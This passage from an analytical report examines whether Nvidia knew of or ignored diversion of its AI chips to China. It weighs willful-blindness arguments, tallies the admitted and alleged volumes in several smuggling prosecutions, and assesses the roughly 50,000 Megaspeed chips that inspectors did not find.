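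His iceberg remark cannot supply a total without a detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that appears in public cases or reporting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the $510 million in the Super Micro case were everything the authorities had found:

- If they had found a quarter of the trade, the total would be $510 million ÷ 0.25 = $2.04 billion.
- If they had found a twentieth, it would be $510 million ÷ 0.05 = $10.2 billion.

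Either result would fit his metaphor.

### The charge of willful blindness

Export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. As Warren and Banks pointed out, officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them. Under BIS guidance, which Warren quoted in June, an exporter that cannot explain a warning sign but ships anyway risks being treated as having known. Deliberately avoiding unfavorable information can also increase the penalty. Investigators could therefore establish knowledge without finding a message in which someone at Nvidia wrote that the chips were going to China.

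Warren and Banks argued that Huang's denials in May 2025 were "contradicted by reporting available at the time", citing the Singapore investigation and the surge in Malaysian imports. They suspected a public relations effort to protect Nvidia's export licences. The investigation and the surge count against Huang's blanket denial, but they are much weaker evidence that Nvidia knew of diversion in the legal sense, because Nvidia cannot identify which customers to stop supplying from a jump in a country's imports.

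The senators asked Commerce to pause all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia until BIS had checked the end users in person. They also asked it to determine whether Huang's statements had misled the officials who granted licences. The pause would have done little about the route they described, since most shipments to Malaysia needed no licence at the time. Commerce had also been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so it had its own reasons to suspect diversion. To establish that Huang had misled the licensing officials, the senators would need to show that those officials had relied on his statements anyway.

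They also wrote that if Nvidia could not detect customers elsewhere who were allegedly diverting chips to China, it could hardly be expected to vet buyers in China itself. The argument has some force, although a direct sale has fewer middlemen, so the first buyer should be easier to identify. It would still be just as hard to check where the chips go after that.

*Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, a request for a congressional hearing, uses Huang's own point that two-ton machines are hard to hide or move to question how so many could have gone missing without Nvidia noticing. The argument is stronger against a server maker or a data centre operator. Nvidia often does not handle the finished machine, so it could miss a lorryload of servers that was obvious to everyone at the warehouse.

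Warren's June letter focused more on particular customers. She noted that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner after prosecutors charged the company's co-founder, and cited reports that chips had reached the Chinese technology company Alibaba through OBON, a company in Thailand. She asked whether the audit committee had reviewed Nvidia's compliance since the indictment, whether outside auditors had examined it, and what records supported the claim of "no evidence". The partnership proves little by itself, because the indictment charged three people and not Super Micro. The question about records matters more, because if Nvidia's executives denied diversion without asking anyone to look for it, that would be evidence that they avoided finding out.

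In a letter on 17 November, 15 specialists asked Attorney General Todd Blanche to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips, or had "deliberately blinded itself". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, organised the letter, and the signatories included David Buckley, a former inspector general of the CIA, and Chris McGuire, a chip specialist from the Biden administration. As evidence, they cited several prosecutions from the past year, which they saw as a pattern. According to ChinaTechNews, a Justice Department spokesperson replied that the department does not discuss investigations, and a source said that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

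A pattern of cases matters under the legal test. Nvidia can plausibly say it was deceived the first time a customer turns out to be a front company, but after several such cases it should recognise the warning signs sooner. The specialists asked for an investigation because they lacked evidence from inside Nvidia about what its staff saw and when.

By December, lawmakers were using the phrase "willful blindness" more loosely. After the House interview, Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" about how his chips affect national security, according to AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). He and Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, repeated the charge in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The excerpts they chose are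 mostly about espionage. In one, Huang said he knew nothing about China's Ministry of State Security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also reported that he was unaware of public FBI warnings about Chinese spying or of the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips.

Such ignorance is alarming in the head of a company like Nvidia, but it doesn't show that Huang avoided learning about a suspicious sale. Moolenaar had offered a gentler explanation on the night of the interview, calling Huang "very naive", as quoted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). He also welcomed Huang's retreat from what Moolenaar described as a longstanding claim that smuggling was "fake news". Naivety is different from wilful blindness, which means suspecting the danger and choosing not to find out. At the Senate hearing two days later, Katie Britt, a Republican, rejected naivety as an excuse and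 suggested arrogance instead, Mollman and Feldman reported.

### How Nvidia answers

Nvidia replies that it acted on its suspicions. Its main example is that it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 without a formal warning from the government. After the March letter from Warren and Banks, the company said strict compliance was a top priority, according to Particle News' *Senators urge Commerce to freeze Nvidia China export licenses*. Huang also told the House committees that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

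The block is evidence in Nvidia's favour, because a company determined to stay ignorant of diversion would have little reason to drop a large customer. But by then Commerce had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records, so the company knew the government was interested. The lack of a formal warning is only a partial defence, because the legal definition of knowledge does not require one.

The site visits are also less reassuring than they sound, because inspectors who cannot open boxes will find little evidence of anything missing from them. The Straits Times reported that the boxes Megaspeed kept closed to Nvidia's staff held servers.

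Huang's two accounts of the block also differ. On 1 December he told the House that he had learned of it only afterwards and did not know the reason. On 3 December he told the Senate that the reason was the unopened boxes. He may have asked his colleagues in between. The compliance staff who made the decision are best placed to answer the charge.

Nvidia's board has since moved in the direction Warren wanted. It announced a committee on national security and export control compliance on the day the 15 specialists sent their letter. NPR reported that in early December Nvidia told the US securities regulator that its investigation into Huang's actions had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. That finding does not show a failure of export compliance, but it makes the board's earlier oversight harder to trust.

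### US officials are not one camp

President Trump has stood by Huang throughout. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. Trump also said that a thorough investigation by his administration had cleared Huang. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks questioned this because Huang had testified that nobody from the administration ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. It would be strange to clear an executive without speaking to him, even though investigators can learn a lot from records and intelligence.

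Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) noted on 20 March that the White House had played down smuggling before the scandal. The administration's own prosecutors had announced the Super Micro charges a day earlier. Rubio has taken a firmer line than Trump. He told reporters in December that there must be "accountability" if chips had reached China in breach of the rules, AFP reported.

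The cabinet has split more openly over Megaspeed. Gioino reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner. In their joint statement of 17 November, however, the departments praised Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick and said they were correcting inaccurate reporting, including claims that Commerce had halted its own inquiry. 黃 noted that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on that date.

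Congress is investigating the regulators as well as Nvidia. On 12 November Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, asked Huang and Teter to appear before Congress and sent a similar request to Kessler. It was their second request to Nvidia, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Members of both parties had pressed Kessler in July over gaps in enforcement and a stalled Entity List, Legis1 reported. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

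After the House interview, Meeks directed most of his questions at the administration. He asked why it had not warned Nvidia, vetted and rejected applications to sell H200s, or adopted new rules against smuggling. The last complaint was partly out of date because the November rule had taken effect 12 days earlier, but until then BIS had left the Southeast Asian route largely free of license requirements. If Commerce suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and let Nvidia keep supplying it, the government bears some of the responsibility for any diversion in that period.

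Scott told Huang on 3 December that he wants to establish "who knew what and when". He had already ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. Those records should show what BIS suspected about Megaspeed during the months when Nvidia was still allowed to sell to it.

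## What the criminal cases prove about volume

Commerce's records may eventually show what officials suspected, but the criminal cases are better evidence of how many chips reached China, because prosecutors have to say which goods went where and when. The cases establish a much smaller volume than the headline figures suggest. In one, a defendant has pleaded guilty to a scheme that moved roughly 1,776 Nvidia chips, worth about $50 million, to China. In others, prosecutors allege that about $890 million worth arrived. The headline figures, such as $2.5 billion for the Super Micro case, include servers that a suspect company bought but that may never have reached China.

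An indictment is only an accusation, which a grand jury approves after hearing the prosecution's evidence and usually nothing from the defence. A guilty plea is an admission in court, but it may not establish the volume, since someone can admit to joining a smuggling conspiracy without admitting how many chips it smuggled.

### The case with an admitted quantity

Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global, from the Houston area, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Senator Warren and many news reports cite this figure, which includes failed attempts as well as completed exports.

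Court documents distinguish the chips Hsu bought or tried to buy from those that reached China. He bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a North Carolina supplier but paid only $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. He sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia with false paperwork, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

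The number of chips shrinks in a similar way. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI computing power, lists only 1,776 for the same case and describes them as "believed to have reached China, per the plea deal". The two sets of figures fit together reasonably well:

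- Share of the value that arrived: $50 million ÷ $160.8 million ≈ 31%
- Share of the chips that arrived: 1,776 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 25%
- Price of each chip that arrived: $50 million ÷ 1,776 ≈ $28,000

That price is close to the $25,000 to $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for other cases, so the dollar estimate and the chip count support each other. Citing $160 million as the amount smuggled overstates it about threefold.

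Some reports of the case conflict. CyberScoop writes that, according to the plea agreement, Hao Global sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses. The orders may have totaled that much, but Hsu is unlikely to have delivered three times as much as he paid for. Covering Katy News reports that law enforcement stopped the $160 million worth of chips that Hsu tried to export, which can't be right if $50 million worth got through.

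The case also includes four different sums of about $50 million, which are easy to confuse:

- Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.
- They paid their supplier $53 million.
- About $50 million worth of chips reached China.
- US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation.

Most of the seized value came from another scheme. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors have charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing company, in connection with the scheme. The seizure shows that there were buyers in China, but the equipment never got there.

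The government had evidence of diversion from Hsu's case almost three months before Huang said in Taipei that there was none, though Nvidia may not have known about it. Hsu's first consignment, worth $10.8 million, left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong. Commerce agents stopped 32 of his chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

The computing power of 1,776 H100s is a little over twice the amount that BIS now treats as significant for a Chinese customer's use of a foreign data centre. That many chips would be valuable to a single company but make little difference to China as a whole. If these chips were the entire trade, Nvidia would be right that the volume is small.

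### $510 million, $1.25 billion or $2.5 billion

The headline value of the Super Micro case is about 50 times the value of what Hsu got into China. Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later. It names Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor.

Prosecutors allege that, from about 2024, the three arranged the sale of at least $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian front company, which the indictment calls "Company-1". According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the servers often went from assembly in the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then through brokers to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips.

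The only servers in this case that prosecutors expressly say went to China are about $510 million worth sold between late April and mid-May 2025. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the period as three weeks and reports that the servers included some with B200s and H200s.

A third figure lies between these two. Epoch AI quotes prosecutors as saying that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, which would be more than $1.25 billion of the $2.5 billion total. Prosecutors reason that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many machines, and they allege that the defendants produced false leases to hide this. The lack of space is good evidence that the servers went somewhere else, but it doesn't show that they went to China.

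The three weeks were evidently exceptionally busy, so their sales rate also can't be projected over the whole scheme. At $170 million a week, two years of sales would come to about $17.7 billion, seven times everything Company-1 is said to have bought.

Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, on the assumption that half the chips were B200s. If the $510 million had the same mix, it would represent about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents:

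$510 million ÷ $2.5 billion × 80,000 ≈ 16,000

Officials have sometimes blurred the difference between what the defendants planned to sell and what reached China. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from a Maryland state agency, quotes an FBI assistant director as saying, when prosecutors announced the charges, that the three had allegedly "conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers" to buyers in China. Even if they did conspire to sell that much, less may have arrived.

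Sun, one of the defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. His plea makes it very hard to argue that prosecutors imagined the scheme. But it adds no public figure for how many servers reached China, so the $510 million is still an allegation.

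Sun's written plea agreement, dated 12 November, requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang is still at large. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

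Prosecutors say Sun helped set out dummy servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were allegedly already in China.

### Earthmade and the smaller American cases

Agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California server business Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024 and passed through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui faces three counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls.

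Public evidence supports some parts of the $300 million better than others. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Those payments account for over half the total, but they don't show where the servers ended up. The clearest evidence about a destination is for one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million. According to the indictment, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that those servers had gone to a buyer based in China. That order is about 2.5% of the alleged value, though prosecutors may have similar evidence for the rest.

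The $300 million also can't be reliably converted into a number of H100-equivalents, because the servers held several kinds of chip in unknown quantities. *5G CATS*, a paper on tracking chips after sale, lists A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 chips (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia sells the two RTX models mainly as graphics cards for gaming.

In an earlier California case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with exporting controlled Nvidia chips by way of Malaysian and Singaporean freight companies. Rajaraman and colleagues report that the alleged exports began in October 2022 and continued until July 2025. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s for this case, which it lists under ALX Solutions, the defendants' company.

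The Florida case is smaller but unusually precise. Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled property, to buy chips and export them through Malaysia and Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four shipments, two of which took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The defendants received $3.89 million from China, and agents arrested all four in November 2025.

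The A100 is an older chip, so Epoch AI counts 400 of them as only 126 H100-equivalents. The case is still a good example of how to report volume, because it separates completed exports from failed ones.

In March 2026, prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to send servers to China through sham buyers in Thailand. The value was large, but apparently no servers arrived. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, including 600 with chips that needed a licence. A company's compliance checks blocked the purchase, and a later attempt to order 500 servers also failed, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the intended supplier as probably Super Micro.

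The Thai case gives some support to Nvidia's view that companies police their own sales. Gerut quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who said the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. Super Micro's compliance staff also held up shipments to Company-1. But compliance checks are a weaker safeguard when the people who want the sale can overrule them, and prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got those holds lifted.

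### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

Asian prosecutors have also brought cases. Singapore has charged three people with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. A conviction would establish that the defendants lied about the user, but not that the servers went on to China.

Epoch AI's list of diverted chips nevertheless includes two entries that appear to come from this case. One attributes about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million to Li Ming, and the other attributes about 10,000 worth $250 million to the company Aperia. Both work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI probably derived the chip counts from the dollar values. The two entries total $390 million, more than the Earthmade case.

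Taiwan's case deals more directly with whether chips reached China. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over exports of B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered mainland China. If each server held eight chips, that would be 592 chips. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that the defendants include one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. The charge against the Nvidia employee is unproven and doesn't show that the company's management knew, but it makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that the whole problem lies further down the supply chain.

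### Adding up the cases

The table counts only chips that reached China, according to defendants' admissions or prosecutors' allegations, and chips that smugglers failed to deliver. A dash means there is no such claim or no public figure.

| Case | Admitted or proved | Alleged | Attempted or seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | $50 million | – | $111 million |
| Gong and Yuan | – | – | $30 million |
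| Super Micro | – | $510 million | – |
| Earthmade | – | $300 million | – |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | – | $40 million | – |
| Florida | – | $4 million | – |
| Thailand route | – | – | $136 million |
| Taiwan | – | $40 million | – |
| **Total** | **$50 million** | **About $890 million** | **About $280 million** |

Four of these entries are rough conversions. The Los Angeles figure is 1,600 H100s at $25,000 each. The Florida figure uses the money wired from China in place of the chips' price, and the intercepted machines have no public price. The Taiwan figure uses the US list price of a B300 server, just over $500,000. The Thai figure counts 600 of the 750 servers, on the assumption that all 750 cost the same.

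Several sums are left out because including them could count the same goods twice. The $50 million that US authorities seized already includes the $30 million from New Jersey. The later Thai order for 500 servers may have been a second attempt to supply the same buyers. The Financial Times estimate of $1 billion for three months of 2025 covers the same period as the $510 million in the Super Micro case, and Epoch AI warns that both figures may include some of the same chips. The US and Taiwanese cases involving Super Micro employees do not seem to overlap, because the chips in the US indictment are not B300s.

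The table also leaves out the remaining $1.99 billion of sales to Company-1 and the $390 million in Singapore, because prosecutors have not said how much of either reached China. Megaspeed is absent because it is still under investigation. Adding the Company-1 and Singapore sums would raise the alleged total from about $890 million to about $3.3 billion:

$890 million + $1,990 million + $390 million = $3,270 million

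The Justice and Commerce departments' November claim of "billions of dollars" seems to include all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro sales. The claim covered 17 defendants in six investigations, which matches the six American cases described here if Hao Global counts as one defendant and Gong and Yuan belong to the same investigation as Hsu. On the narrower count, the alleged arrivals are worth about $900 million, equivalent to 30,000 chips at $30,000 each.

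The $50 million is a firm minimum because later events are very unlikely to reduce it. Hsu has admitted the crime, and his case accounts for the money, the goods and the route. An acquittal in another case would not change what he shipped, and any further admission would raise the total. The figure is inexact because the value is a prosecutors' estimate and some of the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong, where the same export controls apply. Correcting for these might change the figure by a few million dollars but would not bring it close to zero.

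The $890 million is much less stable, and it isn't a minimum, because allegations can fail. EconoTimes reports that five of the US cases have together produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it doesn't say which case that ruling was in. The Super Micro and Earthmade cases make up about nine-tenths of the total, so it would fall sharply if prosecutors have overstated either one.

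A verdict may not establish how many chips reached China, because jurors decide whether a particular person is guilty. They could acquit Liaw because they doubted that he knew where the servers were going, even if every one of them went to China. They could also convict him of conspiracy without deciding whether $510 million or $2 billion worth of servers reached China. The evidence at his trial, especially shipping records and any testimony from Sun, may reveal more about volume than the verdict.

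The true total could also be higher than $890 million. Prosecutors charge only what they have discovered and think they can prove, so analysts who want a total have to scale up for the rest. The Super Micro figure covers only three weeks of a scheme that allegedly began around October 2023. Cases also take a long time to appear. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, but he was not arrested until October 2026. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop. If so, many of the chips that smugglers moved in 2025 and 2026 would not yet appear in any indictment.

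## Megaspeed and the chips that inspectors did not find

Nvidia and its critics disagree most sharply about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia's inspectors found about 86,000 of them. US officials suspect that some of the other 50,000 went to China, but US prosecutors have announced no charges in the case. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Huang has testified that he believes it diverted no chips. Nvidia says it has since located substantially all of the processors.

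### What Megaspeed does and who owns it

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to the chip-export analyst Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Such remote access was generally lawful as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The rental business gave Megaspeed a legitimate reason to buy large numbers of chips.

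It is harder to tell whether Megaspeed met the ownership condition. The company was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming business with state ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Grunewald notes that New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. He adds that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

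None of this proves that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent. Directors can live in one country and run a company from another, and a lender does not own its borrower. But ownership could matter more than where the missing chips are. If the ultimate parent is in China, the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found in place may also have gone to a forbidden buyer, in which case they would count as diverted, though not as smuggled.

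### How the count arrives at 50,000

According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia then checked the company's sites and catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs".

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

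The missing chips were 37% of the imports and cost roughly $1.7 billion, at an average price of about $34,000 each. Assuming that 80% of them were B200s, Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, so Megaspeed strongly affects Epoch's estimate of all smuggling. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing those sales in December 2025.

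The gap between the number of chips imported and the number inspectors found is approximate. The import total is a minimum, so the gap could be wider. The inspectors' total was calculated from servers and racks, so it would change if the assumed number of GPUs per machine were wrong.

The two counts may also have stopped at different dates. In November 2025 alone, Megaspeed brought 17,544 or more GB300 chips into Malaysia at a cost of about $787 million, according to trade records cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Suppose the inspectors had finished before those chips arrived. If the 136,000 includes them, late deliveries explain about a third of the gap. If it leaves them out, the gap grows by the same amount:

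- Included: 50,000 − 17,544 = 32,456
- Left out: 50,000 + 17,544 = 67,544

Stanciuc reports a second figure of 50,000. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that it was 50,000 short. If these are the same chips, Nvidia's inspectors may have worked from an incomplete list, and could have found every machine on it but still missed 50,000 chips. That would explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be, a statement that would have been honest but covered only the chips Nvidia knew about.

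### Where the missing chips might be

There are at least five possible explanations for the gap, and different records would test each of them:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted to China | Suspicions of US officials; one report from unnamed sources | Matching serial numbers in China, or shipping and payment records |
| Moved to another site | Imports exceeded the capacity of Megaspeed's disclosed data centres | Leases and electricity bills at the other site |
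| In storage | Huang says some equipment stayed in boxes before installation | Opening the boxes and reading the serial numbers |
| Resold lawfully | None in public | Invoices, and a check on each buyer and its parent |
| Miscounted | Nvidia's count of partner sales was reportedly 50,000 short | Comparing import, sales and inspection records machine by machine |

Storage fits Nvidia's account best. Huang told senators that some of Megaspeed's equipment remained boxed before deployment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). A cloud company has to store its servers while it waits for a data centre to open. But boxed chips earn no rent and lose value as newer models come out, so it would be odd to leave 50,000 of them in a warehouse for long.

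Chips running at another site would be hard to hide from a power company. A Bangkok company reportedly received roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Grunewald estimates would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. By the same ratio, Megaspeed's missing chips would need about 70 megawatts. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres could hold, Tom's Hardware reports. That makes it unlikely that all the chips were running at those sites, but it is as consistent with storage or an undisclosed site as with smuggling.

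Megaspeed may also have resold the chips lawfully, since it could generally have sold them to another company in Malaysia without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent. Megaspeed could dispel much of the suspicion by producing the invoices.

The public evidence that the chips went to China is thin. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on people familiar with a related Chinese company, that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers remotely or "physically shipped them into China". Remote rental was generally lawful and shipping the chips to China was a crime, so a report that Megaspeed did one or the other does not establish smuggling.

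There is also some physical evidence from China, but it doesn't clearly concern Megaspeed. According to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026), Bloomberg reported that a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had installed restricted Nvidia chips, and it traced one GB300 rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte. If Bloomberg is right, smugglers can get even Nvidia's heaviest systems into China, contrary to what Jensen Huang implied in Taipei. But Epoch AI notes that reporting points to the server maker Aivres and Nvidia itself as Megaspeed's suppliers, so a Gigabyte rack is weak evidence about Megaspeed's missing stock.

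Epoch AI's model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China, which is a fair reading of the public evidence.

### Nvidia's later counts

Nvidia has grown more confident about the missing chips without publishing a number. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and by early November 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "counted every one", as Grunewald reports.

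The two claims are worded similarly but could differ by thousands of chips. If Nvidia had failed to find just 2% of 136,000 chips, 2,720 would be missing, about 50% more than the 1,776 in the Hao Global case. Huang's statement is also weak evidence that Nvidia accounted for every chip, because a few weeks later he could not recall how many the company had sold to Megaspeed. He may have been repeating what his staff had told him.

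Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. If those operators are right and Nvidia counted machines at their sites, even its total of 86,000 may be too high. Alternatively, the machines may have moved since the visits, or the operators may have known their customer by another name.

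On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said that it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously", had cooperated with US authorities and had hired a US law firm to carry out a full inventory of its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). An inventory that listed serial numbers would be valuable because investigators could compare them with import records. A total alone would be much less useful, since Megaspeed chose the firm and has had a year since Nvidia's checks to move or replace machines.

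### The dated record

The joint statement issued by the Commerce and Justice departments on 17 November 2026 gives the fullest official chronology. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had published its own version five days earlier, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The table combines the two accounts with the reported events of late 2025.

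| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | Department of Justice |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open a separate inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Department of Justice |
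| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Department of Justice |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out an end-use check at Megaspeed | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Department of Justice |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips | Stanciuc |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia audits Megaspeed at the US government's request | Grunewald |

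The US departments did not say how many chips were missing or allege that any had reached China. They also did not say on which day in June Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. If Nvidia did so before 24 June, it acted before the BIS inspection, which would support its description of the block as voluntary. Otherwise, it was dropping a customer that federal agents had just inspected.

The US departments called the June check an enforcement action that BIS conducted with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it voluntary and says Singapore first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed through it. Neither government has said how many servers the agents saw. They may have seen few if the check took place in Singapore, because the servers under investigation had gone on to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market.

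Singapore's police have been trying to establish whether someone sent the servers from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They could not rely on the companies' declarations, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for records. They also asked US authorities several times for help in getting information from Super Micro. By November 2026 they had received little. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

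The best public count of Megaspeed's chips comes from Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the result. By late 2025 Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it could no longer threaten to withhold new chips if Megaspeed refused to open its warehouses.

### The block and the chips that arrived after it

Huang told senators that Teter decided to block Megaspeed because of the unopened boxes. But in about August 2026 Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, Stanciuc reports, citing a person familiar with the call. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, and The New York Times did not publish its investigation of the company until that October, so publicity seems a poor explanation.

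The two men's sworn accounts may help explain this. Moolenaar heard both in early December and said that they differed on chip diversion and other subjects, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia under fire* (2026).

In the same call, Teter reportedly said that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says she was the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. The discrepancy matters because a supplier needs to know who runs a customer to vet it properly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that Jensen Huang could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on her or on Megaspeed.

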